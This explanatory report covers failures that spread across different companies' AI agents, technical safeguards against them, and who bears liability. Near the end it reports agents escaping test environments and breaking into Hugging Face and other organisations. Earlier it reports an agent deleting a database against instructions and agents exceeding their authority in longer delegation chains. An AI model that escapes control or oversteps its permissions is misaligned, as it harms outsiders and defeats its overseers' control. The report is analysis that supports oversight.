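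The code is less flexible because it can't detect that a heatwave has cut demand for kettles. If a workflow uses a model at one step, the model can still get that step wrong.

This advice is mainly expert judgement. In the Minecraft experiment described earlier, groups of agents did much worse than one agent at a job with a few dependent steps, which gives some support to the related idea that companies should use no more agents than they need.

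### Structured handoffs

Reid and colleagues illustrate structured handoffs with an invented travel booking. A contractor asks a company's general assistant to book a trip to a conference in Sydney the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The assistant passes the job to a booking agent.

In the first version, the assistant accurately summarises the request in a sentence. It doesn't mention the departure airport or travel class because the contractor didn't specify them. The booking agent usually deals with executives from head office, so it assumes the contractor is one and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

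In the second version, the assistant fills in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class, but leaves two of them empty. The booking agent asks the assistant to get the missing details from the contractor and books the flight only when it has them.

The form works because ordinary software can find an empty field without relying on a model's judgement. But the booking agent must have a rule to stop when it finds one, and the assistant must leave the field empty rather than guess. If the assistant had entered the head office's airport, the form would have looked complete.

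Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective technical measures a company can take. They also cite engineers at GitHub, who blame failed handoffs on missing structure rather than weak models.

Experiments support a narrower claim. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same information about its software tools in three forms: ordinary documentation, a formal schema that defines each field, and a schema with structured error messages. The schemas reduced malformed tool calls, but not calls that were correct in form and wrong in meaning. The model completed none of its tasks in any condition. This was a small pilot with one model, and calling a tool is simpler than handing over a job, but the result fits the "deadline" example.

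A form can also lose the conditions attached to a job. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether restrictions, such as an instruction to stop until someone gives approval, stay intact as agents pass work along. Restrictions weakened or disappeared when an agent summarised the handoff, in some cases even when the summary kept the required fields. The experiment also tested handoffs that put a deadline before the restriction, which could make an order to stop look like a minor change to work already under way.

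Restrictions may therefore need their own fields. One format in *Facts Without Rules* (2026) has separate fields for facts and for the markers that limit their use. With such a format, the retailer could send a customer's phone number with the condition "delivery only", but the supplier's agents would still have to respect the condition.

The main drawback is that someone has to decide which fields a job needs and update them when the job changes. An agent also can't easily pass on useful information that has no field. Each stop delays the job, since the contractor may not answer until the next day.

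### A final check against the original request

A chain of agents can produce the wrong result even when every agent does its part correctly. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the final output with what the user originally asked for. In the travel example, this check would compare the ticket with the contractor's message and home address.

The retailer can do something similar without access to the other companies' systems. When the supplier confirms an order for 1,000 kettles, software can compare the confirmation with the retailer's own records. The retailer sold 90 kettles last month, so 1,000 would last about 11 months. A rule that flags any order for more than three months' stock would catch the error if the check runs before the order becomes binding.

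Many requests are too varied for such rules, so a company may use a language model as the checker. In one design from *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), the checker reads the handoff and the proposed decision, then either passes the decision or lists the requirements it violates. If the decision fails, the system tries once to repair it and checks it again. If it fails a second time, the system takes no action.

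That checker receives the handoff rather than the original request, so it cannot detect a requirement that the first agent left out. To catch such omissions, the company has to give the checker the user's own words as well, which adds text to process on every check.

A system that refuses to act may look unreliable to the person waiting for it. Pan and colleagues, in their paper on reliability engineering, argue that stopping or asking a person should count as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. A company that measures only how many jobs its agents finish would penalise this behaviour.

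### Different models for doing and checking

Because models share many of their mistakes, Reid and colleagues recommend that companies find out which of their agents have the same underlying model, training data or instructions, and vary these. They consider this especially important for agents that check other agents. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents running on the same model often failed together.

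In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) had two small and now old models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answer multiple-choice questions separately. Each model then saw the other's reasoning and gave a revised answer.

| Subject | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Phi-3 | 60% | 93% | 20 | 1 |
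| | Gemma-2 | 88% | 93% | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning | Phi-3 | 95% | 98% | 6 | 2 |
| | Gemma-2 | 95% | 97% | 4 | 2 |
| Networking | Phi-3 | 84% | 92% | 11 | 3 |
| | Gemma-2 | 91% | 90% | 5 | 6 |

The exchange usually helped, especially when a weak model could learn from a much stronger one. In cybersecurity, both models finished above Gemma-2's original score, so Phi-3 did more than copy the better model. In networking, however, Gemma-2 switched from right to wrong answers slightly more often than from wrong to right. When a third model, Llama 3.2, made the final choice there, it corrected seven of Gemma-2's original answers but replaced nine correct ones with wrong ones.

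The experiment included only 58 cybersecurity questions, so a gap of one answer could easily be chance. Sakib and Das also propose measuring how far two agents' reasoning differs, as a warning that an answer may be unreliable. Their results cover the effect of exchanging reasoning but not how well this measure finds wrong answers, so they support getting a second opinion from another agent more than they support an automatic warning.

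The full procedure used five model calls for each question instead of one. A company that mixes models may also need contracts with two suppliers, and has to repeat its tests when either supplier changes a model. Mixing models does not always prevent shared errors. The AI Village agents came from three companies, and all of them still believed in the contact list.

### Asking a question before passing work on

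AgentAsk, a tool from Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), checks each message between agents and determines whether to send a question before the work moves on. It uses a small model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's questions. They then rewarded it for questions that settled a problem and for correct final answers, and penalised it for sending too many questions.

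To find out what the tool should look for, Lin and colleagues examined 824 records of agents working together and sorted the errors into four types. In later tests, they measured how often one question was enough to deal with each type.

| Error in the handoff | Example from the kettle order | Share of errors in the records | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | No delivery address | 29.1% | 82.5% |
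| Wrong or garbled information | 1,000 instead of 100 | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Same term for different things | "Deadline" | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Task given to an unsuitable agent | The freight agent has to negotiate a price | 6.8% | 49.5% |

A question counts as having settled the problem if the tool determines that no further question is needed. The final answer may still be wrong, so the figures in the last column may be too high. The lower figure for terms with two meanings is plausible, because someone first has to suspect a misunderstanding.

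Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, which removed about a sixth of the wrong answers. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

The small model was much cheaper to use than GPT-5. On one set of mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.9% while adding 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost. GPT-5 raised accuracy to 95.1%, but added 29% to the running time and 34% to the cost.

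In a test on programming problems, a version trained without the penalty for repeated questions was slower, and its accuracy was 2.2 points lower, so asking more questions did not improve the results.

These gains are far smaller than the 80% repair rate in the kettle calculation. If questions prevented only a sixth of the failed orders, the success rate would rise from 77% to 81%. The comparison is rough, because some of the errors in the experiment were unrelated to handoffs, and the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. Stronger agents might answer the questions better, or might make fewer errors that questions could fix.

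### Finding the agent that needs help

Yu and colleagues tested whether a company with limited money for repairs could use REPA, their method for predicting how errors spread, to choose which agent to fix. REPA looks for an agent whose work has deteriorated more than the errors it received can explain.

In one experiment, researchers disabled an agent's function and then restored the original instructions of a single agent, chosen by REPA. Accuracy was about 17% with the fault and 31% after the restoration, compared with 32% for a system that had never had a fault. In a related test, REPA found the faulty agent 77% of the time. Choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most worked only 43% of the time, probably because an agent can change a lot just by reacting to another agent's error.

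A second experiment used REPA to choose which agent should receive documents relevant to the question. Average accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than when no agent received documents. The system used 16% more tokens, the word fragments that suppliers count to charge for a model's work.

The 19-point difference reflects the value of giving a well-chosen agent the evidence it needs. It does not measure the value of stopping an error, because the inputs contained no planted errors. Compared with giving documents to every agent, which is a harder test, REPA used only 55% to 60% as many tokens. Its accuracy was 4 points higher on one model, 2 points lower on another and more than 2 points lower on the third. The saving in tokens may be worth it for a company that runs millions of jobs, but less so for one that runs a few important ones.

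Yu and colleagues used 100 measurements per agent as a practical default, and REPA requires access to each agent's inputs and outputs. The retailer could collect this information for its stock and purchasing agents, but it would need the supplier's cooperation to collect it for the supplier's sales agent.

### Narrower authority and fresh permission checks

An agent may treat a request from another agent as though someone has approved it. Suppose the retailer's stock agent can't make payments but can message a finance agent that can. If the stock agent asks for a payment and the finance agent makes it, the limit on the stock agent's authority has had no effect. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

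Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation. If the purchasing agent starts a worker to compare prices, the worker should be able to read catalogues but not place orders. They also recommend checking permission again before every important action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. A fresh check before the sale would have stopped the server purchase described earlier.

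Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had instructions not to run destructive commands, but its access token allowed it to run them. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as you would for a junior employee, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted.

A permission check usually takes a fraction of a second, but if the system that performs it fails, the company must either delay its purchases or let agents rely on old permissions. Narrow permissions also cause more interruptions, because agents will sometimes lack access they legitimately need. Someone then has to decide whether to grant it, which adds to the approval requests that already tire reviewers.

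The main support for these measures is long experience with ordinary software. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents exceeded their authority more often as chains of delegation grew longer, at least in some systems with a central lead agent. This happened even when the longer chains completed more tasks, so a company that looked only at completed tasks could miss the problem. The finding supports keeping chains short, but it doesn't show how much it helps to narrow agents' permissions.

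### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, such as an agent's memory, its files and the database it works on. If something goes wrong, the company can return to the last copy it trusts. Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints for long-running tasks.

Rollback also discards good work. Suppose the retailer saves a checkpoint every hour, an agent corrupts the price list at 10:20, and an employee notices at 15:00. Restoring the 10:00 copy removes the error, but also five hours of correct updates unless the company can separate them from the corrupted data. More frequent checkpoints would save only a little of that work, because most of the loss comes from the delay in noticing. If nobody notices for weeks, all the saved copies may contain the error.

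Rollback can't recall an email or a shipment, and one company can't restore another's database. Rollback therefore works best if agents prepare consequential actions and carry them out later. The purchasing agent could queue its orders during the day and send them at 17:00. Anyone who spotted the order for 1,000 kettles before then could delete it at no cost, but an urgent order might wait most of a day.

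Rollback is a well-established technique that databases have used for decades. Estimates of how much harm it prevents when agents work over long periods rest on judgement.

### Agreeing on terms before a deal binds

Trading partners can write shared definitions into their contract. For example, they could define "deadline" as the day the goods reach the buyer's warehouse, and "authorised" as meaning that the buyer has committed to pay. Reid and colleagues recommend shared definitions for any term that affects what the agents do.

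Agreeing on definitions takes time, and a retailer with 50 suppliers might have to do it 50 times. A marketplace could save its members some of this work by setting one list for all of them, although some would have to change their systems to fit. Neither approach helps when nobody has noticed that a word is ambiguous.

Confirmation can catch some of the remaining misunderstandings. Before a deal becomes binding, both agents send a structured statement of the terms, and software compares the two. If both statements read "deadline: 14 March", they match and the misunderstanding goes unnoticed. But if both agents have to give an arrival date, the retailer's agent will enter 14 March and the supplier's agent will enter a date three weeks later, so the software will detect the mismatch.

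The comparison requires only one more exchange of messages. It would not stop the order for 1,000 kettles, because both agents would correctly give the quantity as 1,000. Someone at the retailer would have to read the statement and notice the mistake, though a clear summary of the terms makes that easier.

Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, a delay before a transaction becomes final during which a principal can intervene. With a 24-hour delay, the manager in the server example could have cancelled the purchase the next day.

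The delay adds up along a chain of deals. The kettle order includes three deals between companies, so a 24-hour wait after each one, before the next could begin, would make the kettles leave three days later. The seller also has to hold stock for a buyer who may withdraw. If cancelling is free, a buyer's agent could order from three suppliers, wait for the best price and cancel the other two. A small cancellation fee would discourage this but make honest mistakes more expensive. The companies could also limit the waiting period to orders that are unusually large or hard to reverse.

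Reid and colleagues offer these measures as expert recommendations. They are plausible, and consumer law has long given people cooling-off periods for some purchases. But a person who regrets a purchase already knows which one to cancel, while a company whose agents make hundreds of deals a day may not find the bad one before the period ends.

### Automatic pauses on shared platforms

A marketplace operator can see patterns that no single participant can, such as thousands of households' shopping agents switching energy supplier within a minute.

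Reid and colleagues recommend automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, for such cases. The operator's software measures, for example, the number of switches per minute and responds in stages. It might first slow transactions, then limit how many each agent can make, and finally stop trading until people have examined the cause. An operator could also require a delay between every agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would dampen sudden swings without anyone having to detect them.

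A company can use a simpler version on its own, such as stopping its purchasing agent after 50 orders or $100,000 of spending in a day. This limits the damage from an error without anyone having to predict its cause.

The threshold for a pause is hard to choose. If it is too low, a pause interrupts honest trade on a busy day, such as the start of a sale, and if it is too high, the pause begins after the harm is done. Reid and colleagues advise operators to keep some thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them, but secrecy also makes it harder for honest companies to plan for a possible pause.

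The case for using automatic pauses with language-model agents rests on an analogy with their main precedent, the automatic trading pauses on stock exchanges. A pause works only on the platform that applies it, so when an error spreads through several marketplaces and software directories, their operators would have to act together. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has convened them to arrange this.

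### Testing several companies' agents together

Joint evaluation means testing several organisations' agents together. The retailer, supplier, carrier and broker could connect copies of their agents in a test environment with invented stock and no real money. They could plant errors, such as a wrong quantity, a delayed reply or two contradictory documents, and count how many reach the customs papers. This would replace the assumed detection rates in the kettle calculation with measured ones.

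It would also take a lot of work. Each company would have to build a safe copy of its systems and might reveal weaknesses to its trading partners. Agents don't always behave the same way twice, so each test needs several runs. If each of the five agents had two versions in use, there would be 32 combinations, and 20 runs of each would take 640 test orders. The companies would have to repeat at least some of these tests whenever an agent changed.

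The retailer could avoid most of this by building its own imitation of the supplier's agent, perhaps from another copy of its purchasing agent. Reid and colleagues consider this a weaker test because the result depends on the retailer's assumptions about an agent it can't inspect. An imitation built from the purchasing agent would probably interpret "deadline" the same way the purchasing agent does, so the test would miss the misunderstanding that occurs with the real supplier. The imitation would also have no reason to bargain hard or mislead, since it wouldn't represent a company with its own interests.

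A simulated partner still helps a company find faults in its own agent. The retailer can test with thousands of strange requests without anyone's permission. A shop that deals with unknown consumer agents may have no better option, because it doesn't know whom to invite to a joint test.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, is building a public test environment called the Scaling Trust Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations with their agents, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. According to ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), anyone in the world will be able to compete for a prize pool of several million pounds. The programme also funds open-source tools for coordinating agents, as well as research into the underlying theory.

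According to its *Scaling Trust* page, ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026. It now expects to open it in early 2027, and has published an initial specification for comment. Unlike tests with a simulated partner, the Arena should involve agents that belong to different teams with opposing interests. But competitors will build those agents for a contest, so the results may be more useful for understanding common attacks and defences than for judging whether a particular retailer's agent can safely order kettles from a particular supplier's.

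## Who answers for a failure that crosses organisations?

Suppose the supplier's sales agent accepts the mistaken order for 1,000 kettles instead of 100. At $20 each, the retailer now owes $18,000 for 900 kettles it doesn't need. It may recover some of that by reselling them. Who bears the rest of the loss depends mostly on what the parties agreed, what each could have known, and what each could have prevented.

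### What each party could have known and prevented

| Party | In the kettle order | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model behind the stock agent | How often the model gets numbers wrong, but nothing about this order | Improve the model and publish its weaknesses |
| Agent supplier | The company that sold the retailer its two agents | That customers' agents sometimes place absurd orders | Build in a limit on unusual quantities |
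| Deployer | The retailer | That it had 12 kettles left and sold 90 last month | Limit the agents' spending and check large orders |
| Counterparty | The kettle supplier | That this customer had never ordered more than 200 | Ask for confirmation |
| User | The employee who supervises the agents | Whatever the agents displayed | Read the order, if there was time |
| Outsider | A small importer whose goods miss the ship because the kettles took the space | Nothing | Nothing |

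The retailer looks most responsible, because it had the stock count and set the agents' permissions. But the kettle supplier could have stopped the error by asking one question, and only the agent supplier could have prevented the same error at all its customers. The agent supplier would also bear more of the blame if it had replaced the underlying model without telling the retailer.

### Is the retailer bound by its agent's order?

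The retailer can't shift liability to the software. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects courts to treat AI agents as tools of existing legal persons, since an agent can't pay damages or appear in court.

US law has allowed for automated contracts since 2000. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the federal E-SIGN Act prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it. The Act's definition covers programs that act without a person reviewing each step, which seems broad enough for today's agents. But the agent's action must be "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, and the Act leaves courts to decide when it is.

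Courts can answer this by borrowing from the law on human agents, which distinguishes actual authority, meaning what the principal has allowed the agent to do, from apparent authority, meaning what the principal's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe the agent may do. If the retailer had privately limited its purchasing agent to $5,000 an order, the agent had no actual authority to place a $20,000 order. But if the retailer had told the supplier to accept that agent's orders and never mentioned a limit, the supplier could argue that the agent had apparent authority. The seller in the server purchase described earlier could argue the same about the spending limit it never saw.

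The retailer could also bind itself to the order afterwards. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that a customer may ratify, or approve after the fact, an act that exceeded an agent's authority. If the retailer noticed the mistake, kept all 1,000 kettles and began to sell them, it would struggle to deny the order later.

A commentary on the legal-news site Mondaq argues that courts need to decide when a principal's delegation and the agent's later actions together amount to consent to the terms, not whether a machine can intend anything. That question is easier to answer for a price the retailer's manager approved than for terms the two agents worked out in free text.

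The retailer's best defence may be that the supplier should have recognised the mistake. In many countries, a party can escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake, and in some places if the other side had reason to know. Here the order was five times the customer's previous maximum, but nobody at the supplier read it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of the software that profited had known, found no intention to exploit such a mistake, and refused to undo the trades. This approach works better for fixed programs, whose behaviour someone chose in advance, than for an agent that decides for itself whether to query an order.

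### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

A negligence claim requires the injured party to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. The best-known case about a company's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt the difference in fare, about C$650.

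The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that a company is responsible for everything its AI agent says, because a customer who relied on an obviously absurd answer might lose. The tribunal also handles small claims, so its decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved a chatbot that gave information rather than acting.

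California has since barred the argument Air Canada made. Under a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie points out that the law preserves other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The retailer could therefore still argue that the kettle supplier should have queried the order.

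A negligence claim is weaker when the parties have no contract and the loss is purely financial, because courts in common-law countries are often reluctant to award damages in such cases. If the customs broker's agent made a careless mistake that cost the retailer $18,000, the retailer might have no contract to sue on and only a weak negligence claim. The small importer whose goods missed the ship would face the same problem if it sued the retailer.

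Proof is another obstacle. In February 2026, Arkose Labs surveyed 300 enterprise leaders and found that only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident (cited by Stojan). The survey measured confidence rather than success in court, but proof should be even harder when four companies hold the records.

### Contracts that limit what suppliers pay

If the retailer's loss came from a fault in the software, its claim against the agent supplier would start with their contract. Goryachev cites an insurance industry report that found standard supplier contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays $500 a month, it could recover at most $6,000. Even if it proved the supplier entirely to blame, it would still bear $12,000 of the $18,000, less whatever it got for the kettles.

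The cap reflects the price of the software rather than the power that customers give it. The same $500 subscription could control $20,000 or $2 million of purchases. The supplier's answer is that the customer chose the spending limit.

Large customers can negotiate their contracts. According to Goryachev, companies' legal and purchasing teams now demand audit trails, a way to shut agents down, and advance notice when a supplier changes the model. A small retailer that accepts standard terms online probably can't negotiate them. Powerful companies can also use contracts to shift losses towards their customers. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French publication ActuIA, reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client.

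### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product. A company that sells a defective agent under its own brand will be liable for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

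The retailer with 900 surplus kettles would have no claim under the directive. As ActuIA explains, the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. It also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but only individuals can claim, and not for property or data they use solely for work. If a household's agent switched off the heating and the pipes burst, the family might have a claim for the damage.

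The directive fits connected products fairly well for the harm it covers. A company can't exclude its liability through a contract with the injured person, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, that person can claim the full amount from any of them. But a claim still requires identifying a defective product. If two agents each work as designed and cause harm because they interpret a word differently, it isn't clear that either is defective.

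The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new approach, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the governing parties disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member argued that people don't consider unsafe products innovative, giving an exploding phone charger as an example.

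### What courts have decided about agents

Two US cases show how differently courts can divide responsibility between a supplier and its customer.

Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser, which logged in to customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a district judge provisionally banned the assistant from doing so, because customers had agreed to the access but Amazon had not. The ban never took effect, and an appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted it on 4 August, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court held that only a person can "access" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

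The ruling is narrow. It interprets one word in one statute at an early stage of the case, which now returns to the lower court, so it does not establish that users are responsible for whatever an agent does. The result also depended partly on the product's design, because information from the screen passed through the customer's own device (Ballard Spahr, 2026). A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its supplier's servers. ZwillGen reports that the judges observed "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

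In *Mobley v. Workday*, the software supplier may be held responsible. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, and he claims that the software discriminated against him. The judge let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make Workday their agent under discrimination law. The website AI Standard of Care quotes the judge as seeing "no meaningful distinction" between software and human decision-makers for this purpose. In May 2025 the judge allowed other older applicants to join the claim. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated.

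The two cases are consistent because the laws involved cover different questions. But a company can't infer from either case that its supplier or its customer will always pay. Neither case involved two companies' agents dealing with each other.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The liability rules above determine who pays after harm. The EU AI Act instead sets duties meant to prevent harm, and regulators enforce them. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for AI systems and models also apply to agents.

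A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the kettle order, the agent supplier is probably the provider and the retailer the deployer. If the retailer built its own agent on somebody else's model, it could be both, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially changing it or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

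In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the duties under the EU AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI for banned purposes, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | Applies |
| Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models | Model developers | Applies; the EU's AI Office has had power to enforce it since 2 August |
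| Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Mainly providers | Applies since 2 August |
| Meet the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules | The same companies | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules include the Act's main requirements on human oversight. Providers must design systems that people can understand, override and stop, and deployers must assign competent people to do this. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists further duties on risk management, record-keeping and incident reporting. Systems already on the market when the rules for listed uses begin will mostly be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later.

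Ordering kettles isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so these oversight duties probably wouldn't apply to the retailer's agents. The Act mainly protects people's safety and rights, which an $18,000 loss between companies doesn't threaten.

### Where rules for one system fit a chain badly

Even when the high-risk rules apply, they assign duties separately for each system. Suppose a recruitment agency's agent shortlists candidates, a second company's agent checks their references, and the employer's agent rejects most of them. Each company might assign a competent person to oversee its own agent, but none would have to oversee the combined process, which a rejected candidate experiences as one decision.

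The duty to disclose the use of AI applies only to contact with people. When the retailer's agent deals with the supplier's agent, neither company has to tell the other that its side is automated, although the supplier might check an order more carefully if it knew that no person had read it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) holds that a provider's first task is to list everything its agent does externally, including the systems it connects to. A provider can do this for software it has chosen, but not for partners its agent will find next year or the agents those partners use. The paper also argues that high-risk agents can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. In a chain of agents, one agent's results can change because a partner's agent has changed, even if its own provider has modified nothing.

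For high-risk systems, the Act requires written agreements that give providers the information and technical help they need from their suppliers. But these agreements probably don't cover a counterparty's agent, because the provider didn't buy it as a component. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, similarly distinguishes agents under one provider's control from those that interact across organisations, where several companies make the relevant design choices. The Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

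### Guidance written for agents

Three other documents address agents directly, and none of them is law.

| Document | Who issued it | What it emphasises | How it could come to bind a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, January 2026 | Limit agents' powers in advance, keep named people accountable, add technical controls, and inform users | A contract, or a court that treats it as a sign of reasonable care |
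| "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" | The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, 2026 | Narrow access, human oversight, logs, monitoring and clear accountability | The same |
| AIUC-1 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up | Audits and tests of an agent's security, safety and reliability | A customer or insurer that requires certification |

The Singapore framework is aimed mostly at companies that deploy agents. It asks them to decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, including how responsibility is divided with their suppliers. The Five Eyes guidance comes from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Baker McKenzie reports that it warns that interactions between agents create risks and that responsibility for agents' decisions is hard to trace. These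 warnings are relevant to failures that cross organisations, but most of the guidance's remedies are steps that one organisation takes with its own agents.

The company behind AIUC-1 arranges insurance for agents certified under the standard, so a supplier that passes the audit can offer customers some protection if the agent fails. Insurers have a good reason to want rigorous tests because they have to pay for failures. But the company gains from selling both the standard and the insurance, and there is little public evidence yet on whether certified agents cause fewer losses. A certificate for the retailer's agent would also provide no evidence about the supplier's agent.

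### Harm to people who agreed to nothing

An outsider harmed by a company's agent has no contract to protect it, because it never dealt with that company. This problem became real in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Anthropic also said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

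Other outsiders were affected. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website in May.

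The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies and had not opened a formal investigation, although one could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

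The AI Act may not apply. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but the intrusion at Hugging Face would have been the same if the agents had been a commercial product.

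California is relying on its general laws instead. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its tests, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. No court has ruled on the allegations.

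Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. The suit also cites the state's ban on blaming an autonomous AI (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. The nonprofit may have to show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems, which is difficult if OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If other courts follow the Perplexity ruling and treat agents as tools, OpenAI could not blame an outside customer, because it was running the agents itself.

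None of this guarantees that the affected organisations will be compensated. A fine punishes the company without compensating its victims, and the new product liability rules don't let organisations claim. They would have to sue for themselves, which they can do only if they know whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face was able to alert OpenAI, but a smaller victim might see only unexplained traffic. Chan and colleagues argue that linking agents to legal identities would make redress easier to obtain.

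These incidents involved experimental agents with safeguards removed, rather than ordinary business agents trading with one another. They are evidence that agents can harm strangers on a large scale, but not of how often a purchasing agent will do so.

### Who should pay?

Making the deployer pay is simple. The deployer chose to use the agent, benefits from it and sets its permissions, and it is usually the company an injured person can name. Liability would also give it a strong reason to check large orders, such as one for 1,000 kettles. But a deployer can't inspect the model or prevent its supplier from changing it. A shopkeeper who built an agent by describing it in plain English would pay for defects they couldn't have found, however careful they were, and the supplier's cap on damages would prevent them from recovering most of the money.

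The supplier is better placed to deal with defects of that kind because it sees failures at many customers and can correct them all with one update. Making it pay for the losses gives it an incentive to look for defects, which is the reasoning behind product liability. But a supplier doesn't know what each customer connects its agent to. If it had to cover every loss, it would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, or refuse to let its agents do anything valuable. Customers would also have less reason to set sensible limits on what the agent can do.

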